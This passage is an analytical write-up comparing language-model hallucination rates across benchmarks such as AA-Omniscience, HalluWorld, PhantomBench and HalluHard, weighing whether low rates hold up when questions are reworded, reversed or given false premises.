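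Whether the causal errors are hallucinations depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues count any false claim about the described world. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3. A wrong prediction about a flood looks more like a reasoning error, as do most wrong answers to the car-wash question. Claiming that a log shows something it doesn't is a clearer case of intrinsic hallucination, and the abstention questions detect this kind of error.

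The chess test compares ordinary prompts with altered ones. The ordinary prompt contains a diagram of the board. The altered prompt adds a line of standard chess notation in which two pieces have swapped places. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, or from one error to 14, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. On questions about the consequences of a move, its rate rose from 1% to 9%. The overall error rate of OpenAI's older o3 rose from 2.0% to 6.0%.

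Weaker models showed no consistent effect. GPT-4o's rate fell from 62.9% to 57.8% with the false notation, presumably because it made so many other mistakes that the notation hardly mattered. Such a comparison is informative only if the model does well on the ordinary version.

Accurate information can also increase errors. In one grid level about cause and effect, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% of the time with one that correctly stated the rules. A tester who saw a similar rise after adding a false notice might wrongly blame its content rather than the extra text, so a version with a true notice is a useful control.

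GPT-5.5's low rates also depend on thinking. With thinking off, its error rate on the ordinary chess prompts rose from 0.3% to 48.3%. That comparison exaggerates the effect a little, because models without thinking could write only 256 tokens, while those with thinking had 16,000 tokens to think first.

On the original AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to figures in arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). This is compatible with its 5% on HalluWorld because AA-Omniscience's questions cover obscure facts with no source supplied, and its hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the denominator. The claim "GPT-5.5 hallucinates 5% of the time" is therefore close to meaningless without the name of the test.

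### Low rates beside altered tests

The next table lists models with a low hallucination rate on at least one ordinary or easier test. An arrow marks a comparison on the same facts or items and points from the plainer version to the altered one. A dash means the studies give no result.

| Model | Low rate | Reversed | Reworded | False premise or missing fact | Tempting wrong answer | HalluHard without search |
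|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4%, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11%, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 5%, HalluWorld grid | – | – | 23%, terminal logs | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | At most 2%, facts in a document | – | – | 0%, absent details; 7% → 37%, invented terms | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0%, with both scientists' profiles | – | – | – | 0% → 3% | – |
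| GPT-5.2 | 0%, with both scientists' profiles | – | – | – | 0% → 10–12% | 54–59% |
| GPT-5 | About 1%, LongFact | 17% → 26% | 0% → 10% | – | – | 65–72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0%, questions on short texts | – | 0% → 24% | – | – | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | At most 2%, facts in a document | – | – | 0%, absent details | – | 80% |

The percentages measure different things, so only those joined by an arrow can be compared directly. GPT-5's 17% and 26% are rates of failure to recall encoded facts with thinking off. Its 10% is the share of correct answers lost after one difficult rewording. GPT-5-mini's 24% comes from a search for wordings that made it fail, and some of those failures were abstentions. For documents, "at most 2%" is the share of questions about texts of up to 64,000 tokens that the model didn't answer correctly.

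More than two-thirds of the cells for altered tests are empty, including all ten for the Gemini 4 models. These models have the lowest AA-Omniscience rates, but there is no evidence on whether their rates stay low on altered tests.

A test of moderate size could fill the gap for Argon. Suppose rewording raised its wrong answers from 2% to 4% of all questions, with 3% becoming wrong and 1% no longer being wrong. A test of about 800 questions, each asked once in the original words and once reworded, would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the work would be checking that the rewordings keep the meaning.

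### The case that low rates are real

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 13 right answers for every wrong one, on a version without the questions that had become too easy. Models score similarly on private questions, so they are unlikely to have simply memorised the test.

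Stronger models have also tended to lose fewer correct answers when the question changes. GPT-5 lost about 10% of its correct answers to a difficult rewording, while four other models in the same test lost 24–40%. With thinking on, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from nine percentage points to two. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong one of two similar scientists about 3% of the time. In HalluHard, the average hallucination rate without thinking fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. If this pattern continues, the Gemini 4 models should do better on altered questions than any of the older models.

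The weak point in this argument is that "stronger" can mean giving more right answers or giving fewer wrong ones, and a model can do one without the other. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but a hallucination rate of 69%. Mythos 5.1 gives more wrong answers than its predecessor, and newer Gemini Flash models did not steadily improve on PhantomBench. Developers can change how readily a model abstains without changing how much it can recall. A low hallucination rate that comes mainly from abstaining on short factual questions might not carry over to questions that invite long explanations.

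### The case that they hold only for the form measured

The best evidence on whether low hallucination rates hold up comes from models that have a low rate on one question and a high rate on another about the same thing. On PhantomBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 20B seldom confirmed that an invented thing existed, but they hallucinated far more often when asked what it meant or where it was. More obscure facts can't explain the increase, because the things were invented.

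GPT-5.5's results on questions that require abstention support the same conclusion. The model recognised nearly every unanswerable question in a small grid world but missed almost a quarter of them in long terminal logs, so its score in one setting didn't predict its score in the other.

HalluHard finds hallucination rates of 54–80% for models that do well on other tests. This looks like the most dramatic evidence that low rates don't carry over, but I wouldn't treat it as the strongest because HalluHard changes the topic, length and scoring all at once.
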